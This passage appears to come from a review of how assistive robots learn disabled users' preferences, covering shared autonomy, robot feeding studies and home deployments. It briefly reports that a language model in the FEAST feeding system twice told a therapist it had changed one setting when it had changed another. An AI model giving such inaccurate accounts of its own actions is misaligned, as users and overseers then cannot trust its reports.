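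The six participants with the most severe impairments gave higher ratings for control, effort and daily use than the other four. The difference between the groups did not depend significantly on the mode, so it does not show that more impaired people want more autonomy. The six seem to have liked the robot better in general. Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest that people who can do more for themselves expect more from a robot.

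Individual answers varied more than the averages did. One man wanted to give a single command and have the robot decide everything except its speed. Another wanted it to act by itself until something went wrong and then ask him how to proceed. A robot therefore also has to learn how much autonomy each user wants, perhaps for each stage of a task.

#### Steering together

In *shared autonomy*, the user steers the robot and software adjusts her commands. The simplest version computes

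movement = α · (robot's command) + (1 − α) · (user's command),

where α runs from 0 for manual control to 1 for full autonomy. Suppose the woman pushes the joystick left while the software wants to move the cup forward with equal strength. With α = 0.5, the cup moves 45 degrees away from the direction she chose, and with α = 0.75, 72 degrees.

In *The Sense of Agency in Assistive Robotics Using Shared Autonomy*, Collier, Narayan and Admoni (2025) tested how shared autonomy affects users' *sense of agency*, their experience of controlling what happens. The 24 participants, recruited from a general pool, used a joystick to guide an arm towards objects. As α rose, the arm took shorter routes, but participants' sense of agency declined. The researchers propose that a robot could monitor the angle between the user's command and the actual movement as a rough indicator of sense of agency while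 it works.

They then gave participants a dial to set α at any moment. Participants didn't touch it during two-thirds of trials, and the average setting was at or near the starting value of 0.5 in just over half. They may have been satisfied with 0.5, or too busy steering to use the dial. A robot can't infer approval from an unchanged setting, just as it can't from an uncorrected movement. Collier and colleagues also warn against applying their results directly to disabled users, whose sense of agency may differ.

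The 2025 review *Human-Centered Shared Autonomy for Motor Planning, Learning, and Control Applications* claims that shared autonomy preserves users' sense of agency better than manual or fully automatic control. Collier and colleagues' results agree with this for fully automatic control but contradict it for manual control.

#### Faster help that the user ranks lower

Users may not prefer the control method with which they perform best. *SAPS* (Zhou, Yang and colleagues, 2026) combined people's joystick commands with those of the vision-language-action model π₀.₅ in three ways: an equal blend, a blend that depended on how closely the two commands agreed, and full user control whenever the user moved the joystick. With a real arm, 13 able-bodied volunteers succeeded in 34.5% of attempts with manual control and 64% to 77% with shared control, and none of them ranked manual control first.

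They also tested the system at the home of a 40-year-old man with quadriplegia (paralysis of all four limbs) who was very experienced with robot arms. He operated large joysticks and buttons with his shoulders. With the real arm, shared control made him 15.5% faster and no less successful, yet he ranked manual control first. He also found manual control the least work, so this ranking doesn't by itself show that he accepted more effort to keep control. In simulation, he still ranked manual control first, even though two of the three shared methods took him less effort (25.0 and 28.3 on the 100-point workload scale, compared with 39.2 for manual control).

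One explanation is that he valued control for its own sake. Another is that he had years of practice with manual control and none with the shared methods, and the researchers didn't tell him which one was active. As with the exoskeleton settings, letting him practise with the shared methods and then asking him again would show which explanation is right.

An older experiment gives some support to the first explanation. Collier and colleagues recount that people with spinal cord injuries used a robot arm over three weeks, and those who steered it manually worked harder but ended up more satisfied on average than those whose arm was fully autonomous. *Cyber Human Interaction* (2022) describes what appears to be the same experiment and adds that satisfaction dropped when the autonomous robot made errors, but under manual control it hardly depended on performance. If people excuse their own mistakes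 but not the robot's, they may rate a learning robot differently for the same spilt drink, depending on who was steering.

People sometimes prefer a mode that gives them less control. In *Voluntary Triggering of Shared-Autonomous Prosthetic Control via IMU-Based Motion Gestures* (2026), 12 people rated manual control of a prosthesis highest for the feeling of control, at 4.17 out of 5. Yet it received the fewest votes for favourite mode, 3, compared with 4.5 each for the automatic and mixed modes. The difference is small, but it fits earlier work cited in *Shared Autonomy via Hindsight Optimization for Teleoperation and Teaming* (2017), in which people wanted more help with difficult tasks even if it meant less control.

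Difficulty depends on the person as well as the task, which may explain why the volunteers in *SAPS* and the man with quadriplegia disagreed. One of Bhattacharjee and colleagues' participants owned a robot arm with no autonomous functions and estimated that he would need 45 minutes to pick up one piece of fruit and bring it to his mouth. The study's robot averaged a minute and a half. A joystick controls only a few directions at once, so users have to keep switching modes, which took up 17.4% of task time in a study cited by *Exploring Control Authority Preferences in Robotic Arm Assistance for Power Wheelchair Users*.

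### At the table

People sometimes object to feeding robots for reasons that engineers had not thought to ask about. In *Study in Spoons*, Rainbolt, Sathanur and colleagues showed a man with quadriplegia videos of a robot arm using a spoon. He had previously used the arm with a fork. When the arm swung overhead, he said he would have switched it off at once. The engineers had planned to wipe the spoon on the edge of the bowl to prevent drips, but he rejected this because it would slow down every bite. They had also worried that an odd-looking spoon would embarrass people in company, but he cared far more about how it worked than how it looked, and wanted a deeper one that held more food.

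He was only one person watching videos, but the engineers' guesses about drips and looks would have given a robot the wrong starting weights. Non-disabled raters may also misjudge what disabled users want. In *Learning Sequential Acquisition Policies for Robot-Assisted Feeding* (2023), three people with mobility impairments found a robot that picks up spaghetti less practical than non-disabled raters did, and were less inclined to use it again.

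People want different things from the same robot when they eat with others. Bhattacharjee and colleagues' participants preferred spoken commands when they ate alone but a screen when a carer ate with them. One said that the voice system interrupted the conversation, although another liked being able to say what he wanted and carry on talking. Participants tended to feel safer with a slower arm when they ate with others, perhaps because they were not watching it, but this difference was not significant. A robot that learned a user's preferences from meals eaten alone could therefore get them wrong at shared meals.

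For *Robot-Assisted Social Dining as a White Glove Service*, Kashyap, Morkute and Alves-Oliveira (2026) asked six disabled people to imagine eating out with a robot. Four needed help with the whole meal and two with particular parts, such as cutting food. The participants described scenes aloud, an image generator drew them, and the researchers asked what the robot was doing in each image and why.

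Participants wanted to direct the robot at a high level without controlling every movement. They wanted it to signal before it moved, with a light or a beep instead of speech. They wanted it to help them raise a glass for a toast, but only when they asked. One proposed a "teaching mode" in which she could show it her preferences, such as how small to cut her food. They disagreed about its size, its colour and whether it should have a personality.

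Nobody in this study used a robot, so it shows what people expect to want. Some of their wishes may also conflict in practice. They wanted the robot to anticipate their needs, which requires it to act on a guess, but they felt that too much automation would restrict them. Someone who has eaten twenty meals with the robot might want more or less automation than they expected.

### When user, carer and clinician disagree

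So far the user has given the feedback, but a carer or therapist can often give it more quickly. The woman may want the cup brought fast and low. Her carer, who mops up the spills, may want it brought slowly. Her therapist may want it to stop further away so that she keeps using her shoulder. All three aims are reasonable, but only the woman's is a preference about help she receives herself, which is how this report has used the term so far.

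The studies include several views on who should decide. One of Kashyap and colleagues' participants thought that the user should give the commands, while an aide who knew her well could correct the robot or explain what she had meant. The aide would help the robot interpret the user's wishes without substituting the aide's own.

Therapists and users differed over what the robot should know. The therapists who reviewed the policies in the paralysis study criticized the software for not using a diagnosis to adjust settings before the user had said anything. They also wanted the robot to announce its actions less often as the user grew used to it, without being asked. By contrast, one of Kashyap and colleagues' participants said that the robot shouldn't know about users' disabilities at all, and the group as a whole wanted it to learn their needs and preferences instead. A diagnosis can be a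 useful prior, suggesting for example that the robot keep extra distance on the side affected by a stroke. But if the robot treats the diagnosis as settling what the user needs, she has to correct its assumptions.

Carers can also overlook or override a wish. *Care-receivers with physical disabilities’ perceptions on having humanoid assistive robots as assistants* describes a woman who needed full-time care from relatives after a stroke. Above all, she wanted to go back to her work for an organization, and she hoped a robot could help her answer emails, but her carer could not make this a priority. A robot that learned only from the carer would probably never have learned about this wish. Carers also differ in how they feed people. *Usability and Functional Outcomes of the Obi3 Robotic Feeding Device* notes that their pace, technique and safety can vary, so two carers on alternate shifts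 might teach a robot different ways to feed the same person.

Yang, Patel and colleagues (2025), in *Preserving Sense of Agency*, studied how people feel about a third party's involvement by asking 21 young adults to rate how much in control they would feel with four kinds of household robot. The table gives the estimated change in their ratings, on a five-point scale, compared with a robot the user steers herself. These estimates are calculated from the coefficients of the paper's statistical model.

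| Robot | Who determines its behaviour | Change in sense of agency |
|---|---|---|
| Steered by the user | User | 0 |
| Acts by itself after the user has taught it | User | −0.87 |
| Acts by itself as it left the factory | Manufacturer | −1.88 |
| Steered remotely by a professional | Operator | −2.00 |

Respondents objected more to a third party operating the robot than to the robot acting autonomously. They kept much of their sense of control when the robot acted alone but had learned from them, which is a reason to use preference learning even if it doesn't improve efficiency. This also suggests that a robot taught by a carer might feel less like the user's own. But the respondents were young, mostly women, and only imagined using the robots. Somebody who already relies on a carer for every meal might answer differently, and trust in the operator affected the respondents' choices between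 robots.

Suppose a woman using the robot gives the answer she intends 90% of the time, and her carer guesses her preference correctly 80% of the time. When both answers to a question are equally likely beforehand, her answer provides 0.53 bits of information and the carer's provides 0.28. If the carer answers four times as fast and makes independent mistakes, the robot learns about twice as quickly from the carer. But if the carer wrongly believes that she likes the cup high, every answer about height will be wrong in the same way, and asking again won't help.

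The robot should therefore record who gave each piece of feedback and use a separate choice model for each person. Different people could also make different decisions. A therapist might set the maximum safe speed, the user could choose any speed up to that limit, and the carer could help when the robot misunderstands the user. This arrangement follows from the positions above, but none of these studies tested it. They also didn't compare the results of a user, her carer and her clinician separately teaching the same robot, which would show how often the three disagree and about what.

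A carer's presence may also influence what the user says. Carers attended some sessions in both dining studies, and in one they helped a participant understand the scenarios. In *User Acceptance of a Home Robotic Assistant for Individuals With Physical Disabilities*, one person found it tiring to have assistants around because of the pressure to be pleasant to them. Someone who feels this way may be reluctant to say in front of her carer that she would rather the robot did the job. Researchers could ask her again in private.

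### When the user has few ways to answer

Shankar and colleagues included only people who could speak or type. Their software could process slightly slurred speech, but the researchers expect it to make errors with more severe speech impairments. Therefore, the method that was easiest for their participants is unavailable or laborious for many people with the most limited means of communication.

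People with severe motor impairments often rely on a switch, a tube they sip and puff on, or small head movements. Bhattacharjee and colleagues had to adapt their equipment for each of their ten participants. In *Assistive Robots for Patients With Amyotrophic Lateral Sclerosis*, a study involving people with a disease that gradually causes paralysis, participants found it strenuous to hold their heads still and to steer a robot arm with many tiny movements. One man said he would rather have a human assistant, but that the robot would become very important to him if he could no longer speak. Such a user would be wise to teach the robot his preferences while he still can, and the robot would have to let him revise them later by simpler means.

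In *Bimanual High-Density EMG Control for In-Home Mobile Manipulation by Users with Quadriplegia* (2026), a man controlled a robot with gestures, which sensors detected from the electrical activity of his muscles. The researchers began with five gestures for each hand but kept only three for the right hand, because the software recognized those more reliably. A choice among five gestures can convey 2.3 bits and a choice among three only 1.6, but the larger set loses this advantage if the software often confuses the gestures.

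For someone who can answer only yes or no, well-chosen comparisons may be the best method available, even though a full set of comparisons exhausted the participants in the paralysis study. Most of the effort is in watching, and answering takes one press. The robot could ask two or three questions a day instead of forty in one sitting, and stop when the person is tired. A participant in Kashyap and colleagues' study suggested something similar for commands. She would press buttons on a good day and have the robot help her choose when she was tired or her hand was sore.

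When a robot learns from so few signals, an accidental one has more influence on what it learns. In *Active Robot-Assisted Feeding with a General-Purpose Mobile Manipulator* (2019), a robot fed eight people with motor impairments successfully in 99 of 100 attempts, and the only failure occurred because somebody pressed the stop button by mistake. That robot only stopped, but one that learned from corrections might have treated the press as evidence that the user disliked how it brought the spoon. A learning robot should always stop when the user presses the button, but ask whether the press was intentional before it changes how it feeds them.

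## Home deployments and case reports

People who use assistive robots outside the laboratory mostly adapt them by changing settings or taking over control. So far, the robots have learned very little from their feedback. In the cup example, the woman changes a setting if she tells the arm to stop 5 cm from her hand, and she takes over control if she steers it the last few centimetres herself. The robot learns from her feedback only if it starts stopping closer to her hand because she has repeatedly steered it there.

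### A feeding robot on campus and at home

*Lessons Learned from Designing and Evaluating a Robot-assisted Feeding System*, by Nanavati, Gordon and colleagues, reports two studies of the feeding arm from the University of Washington thesis. The user taps a piece of food on a camera image in a web app, the software outlines three possible pieces around that point, and the user picks one. The arm skewers the food with a fork, waits until the user is ready, then finds their face and moves the fork in a straight line to their mouth. The user can pause the arm at any time, then retry the movement or go back. The arm also stops by itself if it meets too much force. Near the face, the limit is 1 newton, roughly the weight of a small apple.

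In the first study, five people with motor impairments and one *community researcher*, a disabled person who helped design the system, each ate a meal of their choice in a cafeteria, office or conference room. The community researcher, Jonathan Ko, has quadriplegia and co-authored the paper.

| Person | Food picked up | Median time per bite | Problems the user solved | Researcher interventions | Usability grade |
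|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Participant 1 | 15 of 19 attempts | 2 min 26 s | 8 | 1 | D |
| Participant 2 | 24 of 37 | 1 min 10 s | 2 | 10 | C |
| Participant 3 | 31 of 45 | 1 min | 7 | 7 | F |
| Participant 4 | 30 of 34 | 1 min 10 s | 22 | 3 | A+ |
| Participant 5 | 23 of 29 | 1 min 15 s | 5 | 1 | B+ |
| Ko | 14 of 18 | 1 min 41 s | 3 | 2 | A |

Overall, the robot picked up food in 75% of attempts. It brought the fork to a place where the person could eat in 94% of attempts for Participant 1 and in every attempt for the others. Whether 75% is good enough depends on how one averages the failure rates that people say they would accept. Bhattacharjee and colleagues' participants accepted an average failure rate of 30%, which implies a success threshold of 70%. Nanavati and colleagues took a geometric mean of the same answers and set the threshold at 80%.

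Users solved 47 of the 71 problems in the table themselves, but Participant 4 accounts for 22 of those, mostly because windows kept popping up on his phone. The other users solved 25 of their 46 problems.

The robot has one component that can learn. It estimates from a food's appearance which of seven skewering motions is most likely to work, and it improves these estimates as attempts succeed or fail. The researchers switched this component off in the first study to make the robot more reliable, so the robot used one fixed motion for almost every bite. It picked up only 4 of Participant 3's 17 strawberries, and he eventually asked the researchers to switch to a vertical motion. The researchers list the learning component among the parts they later evaluated at home, but report no results for it. Even when it is on, the component learns the skill of picking up food rather than how the person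 wants to be fed.

A large, unexpected swing of the arm was probably the most worrying failure. When this happened with Participant 3, a researcher pressed the emergency stop but the press didn't register, and a colleague had to shut down the control software. When it happened with Ko, he pressed the button himself and the arm stopped at once. The researchers then made the software reject any route that rotated the joints too far. For Participant 4, the software once rejected the only route it could find, and a researcher had to relax the rule. In Ko's home, the rule sometimes left the arm with no acceptable route to the food.

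How well people could supervise the robot depended partly on how they operated their phones. Participant 1, who used voice control, needed 22 seconds to select a bite, compared with about 6 for people who touched the screen. He also couldn't give commands while he was chewing or others were talking. His phone once mistook a number he said in conversation for a command, and Participant 5 pressed the emergency stop by mistake. Here too, a learning robot would have to check which signals were intended.

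In the second study, Ko used the robot to feed himself ten meals at home over five days. Without help, the robot picked up at least 80% of the bites in five of the meals and brought at least 80% to his mouth in six. Ko steered the arm for some of the rest. An occupational therapist judged that he went from depending on a carer at meals to needing one only on standby.

Nanavati and colleagues draw three lessons from this week. One is that users need to be able to adapt the robot themselves because their physical surroundings vary so much. Ko alternated between his bed and his wheelchair, and the arm had to fit between a mouth-operated joystick, a laptop and a table. He began each meal by checking the saved arm positions and changing any that no longer worked. He tried several resting positions before he found one that kept the arm well clear of his computer, and tested other positions until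 the camera detected his face reliably. When the software mistook reflections on his forehead for a face, a carer put a cap on him.

Users also need several levels of control, because things will go wrong. In some lighting, Ko didn't trust the robot to find his mouth, so he steered it there himself. This took many commands until he worked out a resting position, which the engineers had not thought of, from which a single joint could swing the fork straight to his mouth. He then needed only one button. But he never got the arm to approach from below his eye level, because none of the available settings allowed it.

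Finally, the robot's benefits depend on the situation. Ko used the robot to eat while watching television, while having dinner with a carer, and while a carer did the laundry. He had also hoped to work during breakfast and snacks, but the robot needed too much of his attention. Carers still had to prepare food that the fork could pick up. Ko said it would be reasonable for them to feed him if setting up the robot took too long.

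### How a request changes the robot

Ko changed his robot through menus, while *FEAST* (Jenamani, Silver and colleagues, 2025) lets users ask for changes in ordinary language. Its robot arm gives food and drink and holds a cloth to the user's mouth.

Researchers first showed videos of robot-assisted meals to 21 people who need help with eating and asked what they would want from such a robot. The participants made 46 types of request. One person wanted the robot to move as fast as possible, while another had a breathing tube and needed to eat slowly. One wanted it to choose the bites when eating with others, while another felt less in control after pressing a switch and waiting. Participants also wanted to understand what the robot was doing and to be sure it stayed safe when its behaviour changed.

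By the researchers' own count, the finished system can meet 36 of the 46 types of request, compared with 17 for Nanavati and colleagues' robot. But they already had this list when they built it, and the count gives a mouth-wiping tool the same weight as adjustable speed. The count is a better measure of each robot's range of options than of how well either would suit a given person.

The robot stores each skill as a *behaviour tree*, a branching plan of small steps, some with adjustable values. For picking up food, the speed can be low, medium or high, the robot can wait between 5 and 100 seconds before continuing by itself, and it can ask for confirmation or not. A user who doesn't want to keep confirming might say, "Stop asking me before every bite."

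1. A language model, GPT-4o, receives the request and a description of the behaviour trees. It proposes changing the confirmation value from "true" to "false".
2. Ordinary software checks that the proposal has the right form and refers to steps and values that exist. If it doesn't, the language model tries again, up to three times.
3. The software checks that the new value is within the permitted range. If the proposal adds a step, the step must be a pause, a wait for a gesture or a retreat of the arm, and the arm may retreat only from positions the researchers have tested.
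4. If the proposal passes, the software changes the tree. Otherwise, it rejects the proposal.
5. The language model tells the user in a sentence or two what has changed.

These checks prevent the language model from inventing dangerous movements, but they can't detect a misunderstanding, because they allow confirmation to be turned either on or off. One user's request began with "Top show", apparently meaning "Stop showing". The robot started asking for confirmation when he wanted it to stop, and he had to rephrase the request.

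The limits can also be wrong for a particular person. The software initially kept tools at least 7 cm from the mouth except when placing food inside. This was too far for one user, so the researchers lowered the limit to 6 cm during the meal.

### Six meals in two homes

In January 2025, two community researchers tested the system at home. Aimee Whitneck has multiple sclerosis and can lean forward to take a bite. Benjamin Howe has a spinal cord injury and can hardly move his head, so the robot has to place food inside his mouth. After a training meal, each ate three more: one with nothing else to do, one while watching television and one with other people.

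The robot picked up food in 106 of 122 attempts (87%) and delivered it in 70 of 76 (92%). Both users rated the workload as low and felt more in control than when a carer fed them. The researchers intervened 18 times, mostly because of faults in the hardware or the web app. They did not count three other occasions when they stopped, reset or reprogrammed the robot. They also left out two meals that ended early, one because Howe ran out of time and one because the arm fell, possibly after a drop in voltage. The arm also fell during one of the meals they counted.

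Whitneck and Howe made 29 requests for changes over the six meals. Some worked immediately, such as a request to dip strawberries deeper into whipped cream, but others took several attempts. Whitneck wanted to press a button to end a sip but have the robot sense when she had taken a bite. The language model kept applying each change to every tool, so getting this right took five requests and two questions to the robot.

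A robot that learns only from a user's complaints could learn a preference from a misunderstanding and correct the wrong thing. When the robot dipped Howe's apple slices in ketchup, he told it not to, and the language model responded by reducing the depth of the dip. Howe had been selecting the ketchup by mistake in the manual menu, which a researcher noticed and explained to him.

The available settings did not suit some preferences. Whitneck wanted plenty of ranch dressing on her potato wedges and less on her chicken, but there was only one dipping depth for all foods, so she had to keep changing it. During her meal in company, she set the robot to wait 100 seconds before continuing by itself, but this was still too short, and she watched the countdown while trying to follow the conversation. She said she would choose a much longer wait next time, but 100 seconds is the longest value in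 the published range. That limit was intended to keep the robot safe, but it also ruled out a longer wait that would have been harmless.

The language model's explanations were not always reliable either. An occupational therapist who had not worked on the system made up ten situations and adapted the robot to each. In one, the therapist wanted the robot to bring food without waiting for an open mouth. The language model twice generated a message that the robot would no longer wait for a signal, but it had changed a different setting. The therapist discovered this by asking a question and succeeded on the third request. Users can't rely on these messages and have to watch what the robot does next.

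The therapist preferred the adapted robot in all ten situations. This shows that the requests had useful effects, but each situation was designed around something the default robot did badly.

The system does learn in one respect, since a user can teach it new gestures. The user names and describes the gesture, then records three to five examples of it and three to five of other movements. The language model writes a small program to detect the gesture, and the software adjusts the program's thresholds to fit the examples. Howe taught the system that holding his mouth open for five seconds meant he was ready, so that talking to his companion would not trigger it. He also taught it that holding his head still meant he had finished wiping his mouth.

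Both gesture programs had an accuracy of 83.33%, which, with between six and ten examples, means that each classified five out of six correctly. The software had built the programs from these same examples, so even a perfect score would not have guaranteed reliable performance at the table. In a separate test, three people without impairments imitated restricted movements, and fitting the programs to each person raised a score that accounts for both misses and false alarms from 0.63 to 0.90, where 1 is perfect. The robot learns from very few labels, but it learns to recognize how Howe signals "ready", not how he likes to be fed.

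### Social robots and supervision with cognitive impairment

*Long-Term Personalization of an In-Home Socially Assistive Robot* (Clabaugh et al., 2019) describes a study that placed robots in the homes of 17 autistic children aged three to seven for about a month each. The robot used reinforcement learning to adjust the difficulty of its lessons and the feedback it gave each child. It therefore adapted to how well a child was doing, which may differ from how the child wants to be taught. For example, a child who finds easy games comforting might prefer them even after mastering them.

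Preferences are a harder question for adults with dementia, because they may not be able to supervise the robot reliably. ABC News' *A robot is helping an ailing couple stay in their home* (2026) describes a wheeled robot in the New Hampshire apartment of Brian and Brenda Marquis. Brian has dementia and a traumatic brain injury. Several times a day, the robot rolls into the living room to remind him of things like drinking water or eating lunch. In the exchange the article describes, the robot asks Brian whether he wants to exercise now and tells him to answer yes or no. He says yes and stands up, and the robot's screen plays an exercise video.

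His answer is enough to start the video, but a robot would learn much less from it than it seems. He may want to exercise, or he may be agreeing because someone asked. Suppose a person says yes 95% of the time when he wants to exercise and 10% of the time when he doesn't, and that both are equally likely beforehand. A yes then raises the probability that he wants to exercise to 0.95 / (0.95 + 0.10) = 0.90. If he tends to agree with whatever he hears and says yes 70% of the time when he doesn't want to exercise, the probability rises only to 0.95 / (0.95 + 0.70) = 0.58, and the expected information gain of the question falls from 0.62 bits to 0.09.

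For the agreeable person, a no is more informative than a yes, because it raises the probability that he doesn't want to exercise to 0.86. The robot could also sometimes ask the opposite question, such as whether he would rather rest. If he says yes to both, he is probably agreeing with whatever the robot asks. The robot can also check his answer against what he does next. If he says yes but stays in his chair, it should not record that he likes to exercise at that time of day.

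Even a reliable answer covers only the question asked. If he says yes to exercise at three o'clock, the robot still doesn't know whether he likes the video or would have preferred a walk, and his answer may be different tomorrow. The robot also shouldn't learn to offer only what he accepts, because it would then stop offering water if he often refused it. It should tell somebody when he refuses water or medicine, but it can usually respect his answer when he refuses exercise.

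That person is likely to be his wife. She looks after him from a motorized wheelchair, and she found the robot by writing to a robotics professor after the couple struggled to recruit home carers. If the robot learns from him, it would save her some reminding, but she would have to notice when he said yes without meaning it and check whether he ate the lunch it reminded him about. She says in an Associated Press story carried by ABC News that she and her husband both have physical, cognitive and emotional disabilities, so a designer can't assume that she has attention to spare. A home visitor or clinician could review the robot's record with her from time to time, including any changes it proposes.

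### Chosen settings and learned behaviour

Most of the adaptation in these homes was the user's own work.

| System | Settings the user chose | Control the user took over | What the robot learned from feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nanavati and colleagues | Arm positions, speed, distance from the mouth, when to continue automatically | Choosing bites, pausing, retrying, steering the arm | Possibly which skewering motion to use, but no results at home |
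| Jenamani and colleagues | Speed, distance, dipping depth, timers, voice prompts, when to retreat | Choosing bites and the point to skewer | How to recognize two gestures |
| Clabaugh and colleagues | Not the focus of the study | Not the focus of the study | How difficult to make lessons and what feedback to give |
| New Hampshire robot | None in the exchange described | Accepting or declining an activity | None in the exchange described |

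Neither feeding robot used comparisons, corrections or past choices to infer how its user wanted to be fed. The language model in *FEAST* makes it easier to change a setting, but users still have to work out what they want, such as more speed, before they can ask for it. The researchers manually carried the settings from users' first meals over to the later ones.

This reliance on settings makes sense because a direct request contains a lot of information if the user can name what she wants. When Whitneck asked for a five-second timer, she picked one of 96 whole numbers between 5 and 100, which is worth up to 6.6 bits. At 0.30 bits per answer, the rate in the theory section, a robot would need about 22 comparisons to learn as much. The user also knows when a setting has changed and can change it back, whereas she may not notice a gradual change in learned behaviour.

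Settings work less well when people have to adjust them repeatedly. Ko checked his arm positions before every meal because his bed, chair and plate had moved. Whitneck found that starting from scratch in each new situation could be unnecessary work, and suggested that users describe the surroundings and let the robot propose starting values. Jenamani and colleagues say this would require the robot to learn from a user's past preferences, which they leave for future work.

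Whitneck's suggestion would combine learning with visible settings. After several meals, the robot might tell Ko that he usually moves the resting position to the left when he is in bed, and ask whether to do that now. He would only have to answer yes or no, and would still see what was about to change. The robot should apply the change only if he agrees, since a lack of objection is weak evidence of approval. This would not have solved his problem with the arm's approach at eye level, though, because the robot had no setting for that.

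### What one or two users can show

A study with one person can prove that something is possible. Ko's ten meals show that a man with quadriplegia can feed himself at home with this robot, given a carer and researchers nearby. Such a study can also reveal problems nobody predicted, such as a face detector that reacts to a shiny forehead. The long collaboration helped because the community researchers knew the system well enough to work around its faults.

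Success with one or two people reveals little about how many others would succeed. Even if a robot worked for only 22% of potential users, it would work for both of two randomly chosen people about one time in twenty. These users were also not chosen at random. Whitneck and Howe had worked with the research team since 2022. Ko joined the other project to continue the work of his friend Tyler Schrenk, a community researcher who died a few months before the first deployment, which had been planned for his home. These users all had reasons to be patient with the robot, and Jenamani and colleagues acknowledge that people who know their system less well might find it harder to use.

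The campus study gives a rough idea of how much opinions can differ. On a 100-point usability scale, Ko gave his robot 82.5, while the five participants who had not helped design it averaged 68 and ranged from 42.5 to 92.5. The lowest score came from a man who could already feed himself with a custom-made tool, so his score partly reflects how little he needed the robot, which testing one more user like Ko would not have revealed.

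The researchers' presence also affected the results, sometimes to the robot's disadvantage. They set up the robot, cut the food and monitored the software, which would be hard for a carer to do every day. But Ko said that if they hadn't been there, he would have left the plate out while he worked and taken a bite every half hour, so he might have achieved one of the goals he missed.

A study with one person could also test whether learning helps that person, if the researchers planned the comparison in advance. They could group ten dinners into five pairs and toss a coin to decide which dinner in each pair uses learned starting values and which uses fixed ones, without telling the user which is which. They would count how often he changed a setting or took over control. If learning made no difference, the dinners with learned values would need fewer of these interventions in all five pairs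 only about once in 32 studies. Such a result would apply only to him, but it would be direct evidence that the robot had learned something useful about him.
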